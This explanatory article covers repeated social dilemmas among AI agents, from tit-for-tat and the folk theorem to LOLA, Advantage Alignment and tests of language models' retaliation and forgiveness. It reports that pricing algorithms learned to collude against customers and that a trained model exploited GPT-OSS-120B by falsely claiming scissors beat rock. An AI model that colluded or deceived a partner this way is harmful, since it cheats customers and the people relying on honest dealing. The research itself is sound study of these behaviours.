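# Cooperation and Defection Among AI Agents That Meet Repeatedly

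## Why would self-interested agents cooperate if they expect to meet again?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Engineers train some agents by trial and error, with a numerical reward for actions that turn out well. Others run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, say as buyer and seller or as negotiators for two companies, each can keep its side of the bargain or cheat, and can consider what the other did last time when choosing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains when cooperation should survive in such dealings. Economists, biologists and political scientists developed this explanation with people, firms and animals in mind, and researchers have since applied it to software.

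In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate. An agent cooperates when it takes the action that benefits the group at a cost to itself, and defects when it takes the action that benefits itself at the group's expense. Common examples are rival states setting their military budgets and two competing firms setting their prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, both fit a repeated game better than a single encounter. In a repeated game, agents play the same simple game round after round, with the same actions and payoffs, and see past results.

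Here, "self-interested" means only that an agent tries to raise its own payoff, whatever that payoff represents, so two agents raising money for rival charities can face the same dilemma as two thieves.

### A single round

In the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they face only a minor firearms charge. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Tucker added the prison sentences and the name.

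*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models in social dilemmas, uses simple payoffs. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point, and its partner gains 2. The table lists the agent's own payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns the agent one point more either way, so it doesn't need to guess what its partner will do, or even know the partner's payoffs. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The partner faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the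 game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

### A known last round

Repetition by itself doesn't change this result. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. The farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first, but he expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in. So he stays at home, and both lose corn they could have saved by helping each other.

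The same reasoning works for a longer game. Suppose two agents know that they will play exactly ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both defect in the tenth because no rounds follow it. Both then defect in the ninth too, since cooperating there can't change what happens in the tenth. This argument, called backward induction, extends to every earlier round. Each agent scores 10 points over the ten rounds, compared with 20 for steady cooperation. Constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game. In this stricter kind of equilibrium, the strategies must remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.

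The argument is valid, but it assumes a great deal. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, each agent is still supposed to believe that a rational partner will defect in the ninth. People don't play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a rational player thinks there is even a small chance that its partner is committed to returning cooperation for cooperation, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. This result is slightly uncomfortable because it makes cooperation depend on the players being wrong or ignorant about each other. It also leaves many uncooperative equilibria in place.

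### An uncertain last round

The standard way to avoid backward induction is to leave the last round uncertain. Game theorists specify a continuation probability, δ, also called the shadow of the future, which is the chance that another round follows the current one. The game then lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, so five rounds when δ is 0.8. Every round must have some chance of being followed by another. If both agents knew that the game could not go beyond round 1,000, they would expect defection in round 1,000 and could reason backwards from there.

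Experimenters can't let a match run forever. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies. Each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last, and they stopped any match that reached 30 rounds. Their list of what they told each model includes the ending probability but not the cap. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, ran 15 rounds and gave each later round less weight in the score. Mathematically, it makes little difference whether δ is a chance of continuing or a discount on later payoffs.

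Now take an agent that cooperates until its partner first defects and then defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. What should its partner do? A partner that always cooperates gets 2 in this round, 2 in the next with probability δ, 2 in the one after that with probability δ², and so on:

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1−δ)

A partner that defects now gets 3 once. From then on the grim-trigger agent defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round brings 1:

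3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1−δ)

Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when 2/(1−δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2.

| Continuation probability δ | Value of always cooperating | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 |

Defecting gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1−δ). At δ = 1/2 that number is one, so the gain and loss cancel, which is why the threshold is one half. At δ = 0.8 it is four, and the defector ends up 3 points worse off on average. Payne and Alloui-Cros use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The defector then gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold is again one half. Their 75% chance that the game ends after each round gives a δ of 0.25, well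 below the threshold.

The injured agent's threat is credible even though endless mutual defection is bad for both. Once each agent expects the other to defect from then on, each does best by defecting too. Grim trigger on both sides is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is high enough. The calculation assumes that each agent sees what the other did and that the next round offers the same moves and stakes. The second assumption can fail in the board game Diplomacy, where a betrayed player may have no army left to retaliate with.

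### Cooperation is one equilibrium among many

The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, generalises this calculation. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version that covers any outcome giving every agent more than a single-round equilibrium does. If δ is high enough, agents can sustain such an outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium by threatening to revert to the single-round equilibrium after any deviation.

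Full cooperation is only one of many such outcomes. For example, two agents might cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, each ready to defect for ever if the other breaks the pattern. At δ = 0.8, an agent at the start of an odd round gets about 7.8 points by keeping to the pattern and 7 by defecting immediately, so neither breaks it, although both would get 10 by always cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem for the prisoner's dilemma as saying that, for any frequency of mutual cooperation from never to always, some equilibrium has that frequency.

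Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however long the agents expect to go on meeting. An agent whose partner will always defect loses a point each time it cooperates and gains nothing later. Two agents that always defect collect 5 points each at δ = 0.8, half of what they would have earned by cooperating, but neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Repetition makes cooperation rational for an agent that expects its partner to respond in kind, but it doesn't create that expectation. So an experimenter who watches two agents defect against each other for a hundred rounds can't conclude that either has reasoned badly.

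### Axelrod's tournaments and tit-for-tat

With so many equilibria available, an agent can't work out from theory alone how to play against a partner it knows nothing about. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies in practice by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He ran every program against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The first tournament had fourteen entries, and the simplest, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and tit-for-tat won again in a field of 63.

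Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is "nice", meaning it never defects first, and the eight nice programs in his tournament took the top eight places. It also retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again, and is clear enough for the partner to work out what strategy it is facing. Its punishment is much lighter than grim trigger's. At δ = 0.8, a partner that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gets 3, then 0, then 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 9.4. That is slightly less than the 10 it would expect from cooperating throughout, and much more than the 7 it could get at most after defecting against grim trigger.

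Later work has made tit-for-tat look less impressive. It can't outscore its partner in any single match, since it defects only after the partner has defected, so its victories came entirely from doing fairly well with many different partners. Its ranking therefore changes with the partners and the format. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reanalysis in which the programs first competed in small random groups and the group winners then met in a final. With Axelrod's original entrants, the programs that had come second and sixth did considerably better than tit-for-tat. Of the tournaments that marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty in the one that most closely replicated his. A small neural network, trained against a public library of some 230 strategies, would have beaten it in both of the original tournaments. That result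 counts against Axelrod's advice to be clear, because such a network is hard to read. No strategy is best with every partner. Constant defection does best among partners who ignore the past, while an agent among grim-trigger players should never defect.

### What mistakes do

All this assumes that agents do what they intend and correctly observe what their partners did. Game theorists call failures of either kind noise. Language models can fail in both ways, because they may misread the record of play and their output is normally sampled partly at random.

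Noise lowers tit-for-tat's payoffs. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other player copies the defection while the first returns to cooperating. They then swap roles every round, scoring 3 and 0 by turns, so each averages 1.5 instead of the 2 they got by cooperating. One accident produces only this alternation, not the "death spiral" of mutual defections that Payne and Alloui-Cros describe. It takes a second accident at the wrong moment to make both players defect at once, and a further accident can also restore cooperation. But over a long game, with any constant error rate below one half, the average settles at 1.5, which is what two players would get by choosing their moves with coin tosses.

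The injured player would have done better to forgive the first accidental defection. At δ = 0.8, forgiving earns 10 points from that moment on, while retaliating earns about 8.3. Because carrying out the punishment isn't always in the punisher's interest, tit-for-tat, unlike grim trigger, is generally not subgame perfect. Generous tit-for-tat therefore sometimes answers a defection with cooperation (10% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's version). But an agent that forgives too often can be exploited. Against a partner that forgives with probability *q*, a constant defector averages 3*q* + (1−*q*), or 1 + 2*q*, points per round in a long game. At *q* = 1/2 this equals 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and at higher values of *q* constant defection earns more than cooperating.

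Another strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move earned 2 or 3 points and changes it otherwise. If one of two such players defects by accident, the player who cooperated switches to defection, while the other, having just earned 3, keeps defecting. Both then earn 1 and switch, so cooperation returns two rounds after the accident. In evolutionary simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, where higher-scoring strategies grew more common and random variants kept appearing, 90% of runs ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay lose-shift dominated more than 90% of those. The strategy's weakness is that it tries cooperation again every second round against a constant defector. Grim trigger has the opposite fault, since a single accident ends cooperation for good.

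### More than two agents

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of *n* agents holds one point and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor greater than 1 but less than *n*, and all *n* agents share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Tewolde and colleagues use three agents and a factor of 1.5.

| | Neither of the others contributes | One contributes | Both contribute |
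|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contributes | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Agent keeps its point | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Each contributed point grows to 1.5 and is split equally among the three agents, so the contributor gets back only half a point. An agent therefore does half a point better by keeping its point, whatever the other two do, even though each agent gets 1.5 if all contribute and only 1 if none does. An agent that takes its share of the benefit without contributing is called a free rider.

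Repetition helps here in the same way as before. If everyone contributes until someone fails to, and never again after that, contributing is worth 1.5/(1−δ) and free riding is worth 2 + δ/(1−δ), so the threshold is again δ = 1/2. With the factor held at 1.5, the threshold rises towards two thirds as the group grows. The practical difficulty is that an agent that stops contributing hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider, whereas in a pair it would hurt only the partner that cheated. The other contributors may also mistake its withdrawal for free riding and stop contributing too.

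### Promises, and what to do about a bad partner

Agents that can exchange messages can also promise to cooperate. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk because sending them doesn't affect payoffs or bind anyone. They don't remove the dilemma in a single round. As Tewolde and colleagues note, defection remains the dominant action whatever the agents said beforehand, and a self-interested agent would promise to cooperate either way. Messages can be more useful in a repeated game, which has many equilibria, because they can help two agents settle on the same one. An agent can also make its future cooperation depend on whether its partner does what it said it would do.

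Promise-breaking means not doing what one publicly announced or agreed to do, whether or not this harms anyone. It only partly overlaps with defection. If an agent announces that it will defect, defecting breaks no promise, but cooperating does, even though it benefits the partner.

An agent that has met a defector or a promise-breaker can withdraw its own cooperation. This is direct reciprocity, treating a partner as that partner treated you, and both tit-for-tat and grim trigger work this way. Defecting against a defector gives the agent a payoff of 1 instead of 0 in that round, but the pair may lose future cooperation. In some versions of the game, the agent can also refuse to play. If leaving gives a higher payoff than mutual defection but a lower one than mutual cooperation, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent gains by leaving.

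Sanctioning goes further by lowering the payoff of an agent that defected or broke an agreement, usually by giving up some of one's own payoff. Suppose an agent could give up 1 point to take 3 from a partner that had just defected against it. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring 0 instead of 3, and anyone certain of the penalty would cooperate even in a single round. In a group, a penalty also has the advantage of affecting only the free rider. But the harm is already done by the time an agent can punish, so an agent that won't meet the defector again gains nothing by giving up the point. Punishing therefore poses the same dilemma as cooperating. An agent that contributes but leaves punishment to others is a second-order free rider, and a group made up entirely of them punishes nobody. Even so, people in laboratory experiments often pay to punish.

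The injured agent can also tell others, by gossip or a public review. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches agents who have not dealt with it. It makes indirect reciprocity possible, in which agents treat a partner according to how that partner treated others, and it allows a threat of lost cooperation to work even between agents that will never meet twice. But a record of defections can be hard to interpret. An agent that defected last week may have cheated an honest partner, or it may have been punishing a known cheat. Telling these apart requires information about the other party's earlier conduct, and perhaps about the conduct of that party's partners too. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium when agents see this longer chain of records. They prove only that it can be a Nash equilibrium, which allows threats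 that nobody would want to carry out, when agents see just their partner's own past rounds. The evidence they cite suggests that human behaviour better fits the simpler kind of judgement, in which people look at what a partner did and pay little attention to whom it was done to.

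## What do agents trained by reward learn to do in repeated dilemmas?

The folk theorem describes which outcomes two agents could settle on, but it doesn't predict which one they will reach if they start out knowing nothing. Researchers have studied this using reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. Training makes many small changes to an agent's policy, the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. When two agents train against each other and each learns only from its own reward, they often end up defecting, even where continued cooperation would be an equilibrium.

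### Why each agent learns to defect

In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two untrained agents choose at random, so each cooperates about half the time whatever happened in the previous round. Against such a partner, cooperating earns 1 point on average and defecting earns 2. Cooperating doesn't earn more in later rounds either, because the partner doesn't yet react to anything. Each agent's first update therefore makes it more likely to defect. Each then faces a partner that cooperates less often, but defecting still earns a point more. Further updates keep making defection more likely until both agents defect almost every time, and then neither can gain by changing alone.

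An agent's cooperation could lead its partner to cooperate in two ways. The partner's current policy may already reciprocate cooperation, in which case the agent learns this from its own rewards. Or the partner may learn, over many games, that cooperating with this agent brings higher rewards. An independent learner treats its partner as part of a fixed environment, so its updates don't account for the effect of its own cooperation on what the partner learns.

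Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learning agents against a fixed strategy, tit-for-tat, and against each other. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. All the agents learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more trouble against another Q-learner, partly because its behaviour kept changing as it learned. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer periods of experimentation did best.

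*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives a cleaner demonstration. Its payoffs are the ones above minus 3, and its agents could condition each move on both players' previous moves, so tit-for-tat was available. With a discount factor of 0.96, well above the threshold of one half, pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02 points per round over 50 training runs (after adding the 3 back), compared with the 1 point they would have received from constant mutual defection.

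### Independent learners on a grid

In a repeated matrix game, defecting is a single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies games in which cooperating or defecting takes a series of actions that agents must learn. In one of these games, Gathering, two players move around a grid collecting apples worth 1 point each. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, but removing it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful.

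When apples grew back fast enough, one player couldn't collect them all and so gained nothing by removing the other. The peaceful agents therefore hadn't necessarily solved a dilemma.

Agents that gave more weight to future reward defected more readily, the opposite of what the theory of repeated games would suggest. Leibo and colleagues think this happened in the game Gathering because an attack takes time now but lets the attacker have the apples to itself later. Their agents chose each action using only their current view, so they couldn't retaliate against a returning rival for an earlier attack. Without that memory, an agent that gives more weight to future reward has more reason to attack, and no prospect of later retaliation deters it.

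In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it. Agents with larger neural networks cooperated more in Wolfpack but were more aggressive in Gathering. Hunting together takes more coordination than hunting alone, and aiming at a rival is harder than picking apples. So some of what looks like a choice between cooperation and defection in trained agents may just reflect which is easier to learn. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can't show this effect, since both moves are equally easy to make.

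### Taking the partner's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule so that an agent does take account of its effect on its partner's learning. Let θ¹ and θ² stand for the numbers that fix the two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be their expected total payoffs. An independent learner moves θ¹ in the direction that raises V¹(θ¹, θ²), with θ² held fixed. An agent using learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, instead tries to raise

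V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

where Δθ² is the partner's next learning step. LOLA assumes that the partner is an independent learner, so this step goes in whatever direction raises V². The direction depends on θ¹, because the partner is learning from games against this agent. If each policy had only one adjustable number, the agent would change its own in proportion to

∂V¹/∂θ¹ + η × (∂V¹/∂θ²) × (∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ²)

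The first term is the independent learner's update. The second multiplies the agent's gain from a change in its partner's policy by the effect of its own policy on the direction in which the partner learns. The constant η is the partner's step size.

To see why this can produce tit-for-tat, suppose the agent cooperates with probability *p* after its partner cooperates and *q* after its partner defects. By cooperating, the partner gives up 1 point now but raises its chance of gaining 2 points from the agent's cooperation next round by *p* − *q*. The partner therefore gets more discounted reward by cooperating when 2δ(*p* − *q*) > 1, where δ is the discount factor. At the discount factor of 0.96 used by Foerster and colleagues, *p* − *q* must be larger than about 0.52.

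Two untrained agents start with a gap near zero, and an independent learner has no reason to widen it. If its partner doesn't react, it gets one point less by answering cooperation with cooperation than by defecting. The extra term in LOLA gives the agent a reason to widen the gap, because a wider gap shifts the partner's next update towards cooperation, and each additional cooperative move by the partner earns the agent 2 points. The gap is widest under tit-for-tat, where *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.

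Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with 81% probability when they could calculate their payoffs exactly, and 66% when they had to estimate them from sampled games. Foerster and colleagues also matched the two kinds of learner against each other. The table gives the row agent's average points per round, again with 3 added back.

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
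| Agent learns independently | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| Agent uses LOLA | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An agent does better with LOLA whatever learning rule its partner uses. Choosing a learning rule is therefore not a dilemma in this game, because the best choice for each agent is also the best for the pair. Foerster and colleagues then tried to exploit LOLA with an agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA and looked one level further ahead. It earned 1.83 against a LOLA agent, less than the 1.96 it would have earned by using LOLA itself. But they tested only opponents that learn by similar small steps, and expected that other methods might succeed.

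LOLA also has a practical limit. In its basic form, an agent needs access to the parameters of its partner's policy, which a competitor is unlikely to share. In the Coin Game, red and blue agents get a point for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other's colour makes the other agent lose 2 points. Independent learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's policies, but only about 60% when they had to infer the policies from behaviour. *COLA* (2022), a follow-up paper, also points out that when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner, so each expects to shape its partner without adapting to being shaped itself.

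A designer can also build reciprocity into agents rather than have them learn it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) constructed tit-for-tat agents for more complex games. Foerster and colleagues describe the method as training one cooperative policy and one defecting policy, then switching between them. This is a reasonable way to get a reciprocating agent, but it can't show whether self-interested learners would become reciprocal without help.

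### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

The best-known evidence that independent learners can sustain cooperation comes from economics. Two firms that keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, and each could gain for a while by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market of this kind.

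In the main version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and in every period each picks one of 15 prices. The single-round equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit has roughly double that margin. Each program sees only the two prices charged in the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. After each period, it updates its estimate for the combination that has just occurred:

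new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on the future. The programs choose prices at random at first and experiment less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and treated learning as finished once neither program's preferred responses had changed for 100,000 periods. Learning took from about 400,000 to several million periods.

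Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation, the programs earned profits of 70% to 90% on a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is the profit of a perfect cartel. In the setting studied most closely, two firms reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to retaliate, so Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue as they had learned. The rival cut its own price by about 13% from a starting price of 1.78, whatever the size of the first cut. The two then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on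 average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. The programs never learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the programs' constant experimentation, which would keep setting it off by accident.

### Real retaliation or an accident of learning?

Sceptics can explain the high prices more simply, as a failure to learn that undercutting is profitable rather than a result of threatened punishment. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. If undercutting went badly early on, the program may keep an outdated low estimate of its value and stop trying it once experimentation fades. Calvano and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They cite an earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learners without memory of past moves, and so without the ability to punish, held back output and raised prices even more than those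 with memory.

The paper's main reply is to remove the conditions that make retaliation possible or worthwhile. Without memory, the programs priced almost competitively. With δ lowered to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. The response to small price cuts also looks like punishment. Both programs went on to charge even less than the initial reduced price, which is hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to a stable level.

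Other results fit the sceptical explanation better. In the main setting, only about half of the sessions ended with both programs playing best replies to each other, although the programs in the other sessions usually lost very little by falling short. As δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly again, which the authors attribute to a side effect on learning. More seriously, when a firm entered and left the market at random, punishments became mild and undercutting was often profitable, yet the profit gain remained far above the competitive level. The programs' failure to find profitable price cuts probably explains some of the high prices in those sessions. In the basic two-firm market, the forced-cut experiment is strong evidence that the retaliation would deter a rival that understood it, but it doesn't show that the programs first raised their prices because of that threat.

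When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with a new partner, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so the experiment doesn't show that the programs could collude with partners they hadn't trained with. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though to a somewhat lower level. The programs had apparently learned a convention that worked with one partner and had to learn another for the next.

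Independent learning often leads to defection, but not always. It remains unclear why the pricing programs escaped mutual defection when Foerster and colleagues' learners didn't, because neither experiment isolates the feature that made the difference. Both kinds of learner could remember the previous round. The pricing programs used lookup tables and experimented for a very long time, two of the features that helped in Sandholm and Crites's study, but they also had many more options to choose from and a different learning rule.

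### Training language models

Unlike all these agents, language models don't start from random behaviour. They have already learned from a great deal of human writing, and developers have usually trained them to be helpful. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this background keeps them from learning to defect. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. All of them began with better results than mutual defection would give, but drifted towards defection as training went on.

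The same thing happened in Trust-and-Split, a game designed to require conversation. In each round, both players receive a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. After exchanging messages, each player proposes how many coins to take. If they together ask for more than there are, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. The pair does best if both tell the truth and the player who values the coins more takes them all. Models trained on their own rewards reported their hands honestly, but then each claimed every coin.

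Piche and colleagues then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which builds on the same idea as LOLA but needs little enough computation to use with large models. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a high advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the partner's advantage from the action by the agent's own recent advantages. The term reinforces actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing well, and discourages them if it has been doing badly. When the researchers removed this term, every training run ended in greedy play.

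For comparison, they trained models to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. Greedy agents are those trained only on their own reward.

| Training | Reward with its own kind | Reward against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
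| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the sum of rewards produced agents that cooperated very well but that any greedy agent could exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but were much harder to exploit. They still did slightly worse than the greedy agents they faced, and they took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the first round to an agent that always defected, then defected too.

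A harder test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit a fixed one. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. When the researchers trained a new model the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new model learned to cooperate because it could find no strategy that earned a higher reward.

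Language models trained with Advantage Alignment can learn both to cooperate and to resist exploitation, but the method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. Every success involved Qwen 2.5 models, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down into malformed output. The method also needs access to both agents' rewards during training, which rival companies might refuse to share. Advantage Alignment agents met separately trained greedy and cooperative agents, but the only Advantage Alignment partners they met came from their own training run. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs lost most of their cooperation when they met an unfamiliar partner, and two separately trained Advantage Alignment agents might too.

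## How do language models treat a partner who cooperates or defects?

Piche and colleagues gave their language models extra training on the games. Most models in use have had no such training and choose a move from a written description of the situation. Several research groups have tested such models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to see whether they retaliate against a defection and whether they later forgive it.

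### Reading a strategy from behaviour

A round can end in four ways: both agents cooperate, only the partner defects, only the agent itself defects, or both defect. An agent that looks back no further than the last round has what game theorists call a memory-one strategy. Five numbers fully describe such a strategy, namely the agent's chance of cooperating in the first round and its chance of cooperating after each of the four results. The table compares three memory-one strategies that begin by cooperating. One of them, Forgiver, defects only after a round in which its partner alone defected.

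| Result of the last round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Only the agent defected | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

All three retaliate, so the first retaliation doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a partner cooperates in round 1, defects in rounds 2 and 3, and cooperates from then on.

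| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Forgiver | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Forgiver offers cooperation in round 4, right after both players defected. Tit-for-tat cooperates again only after the partner has, and grim trigger never cooperates again. If the partner had defected only in round 2, tit-for-tat and Forgiver would have made identical moves throughout. A single defection is therefore enough to distinguish grim trigger from the other two strategies, but not to show whether an agent would be the first to cooperate after both have defected.

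Researchers can estimate the five numbers by letting a model play and counting how often it cooperates after each result. But if two models keep cooperating with each other, researchers never see how either responds to a defection. They can instead describe a finished round to the model and ask for its next move. This covers every case, but the history is invented.

### Five models and their strategies

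In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked the models to choose moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They labelled the moves L and R and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma in the prompt. They gave payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, said that the interaction lasted "several rounds", and requested a single letter with no explanation. They put each question to each model 50 times, and the table shows how many times the model cooperated.

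| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only partner defected | Only model defected | Both defected | Nearest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
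| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat, roughly |

All five models kept cooperating with a partner that cooperated, and four of them retaliated every time against a partner that had just exploited them. After mutual defection, Claude and GPT-5 always tried cooperating again, while GPT-4o never did.

These counts are less precise than they look because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time. Fifty identical answers are therefore closer to one answer repeated than to the choices of 50 people. Pal and colleagues also describe Gemini and GPT-4o as remorseless because both kept defecting after exploiting a cooperator. But the prompt reported only one past round, so it didn't show whether the model's own defection had been unprovoked or a fair response to something earlier.

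Some answers changed when the prompt reported two past rounds instead of one. Claude defected in all 50 trials against a partner that had exploited it two rounds earlier, even though both had cooperated since. Llama became more lenient toward an exploiter if mutual cooperation had come before the defection, cooperating in 38 of 50 trials, up from 13 of 50 with one round of history. It never cooperated with a partner that had exploited it in both rounds. Whether a label such as "Forgiver" fits a model therefore depends on how much history the prompt includes.

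### Do the models respond to the length of the game and the stakes?

Pal and colleagues also tested the models on a single encounter with no later rounds. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, and Gemini cooperated in 8 of 50 trials. These four models therefore cooperated less in a single encounter than in the repeated game, as theory predicts. Llama cooperated in all 50 trials, so the prospect of later rounds can't explain its cooperation in the repeated game.

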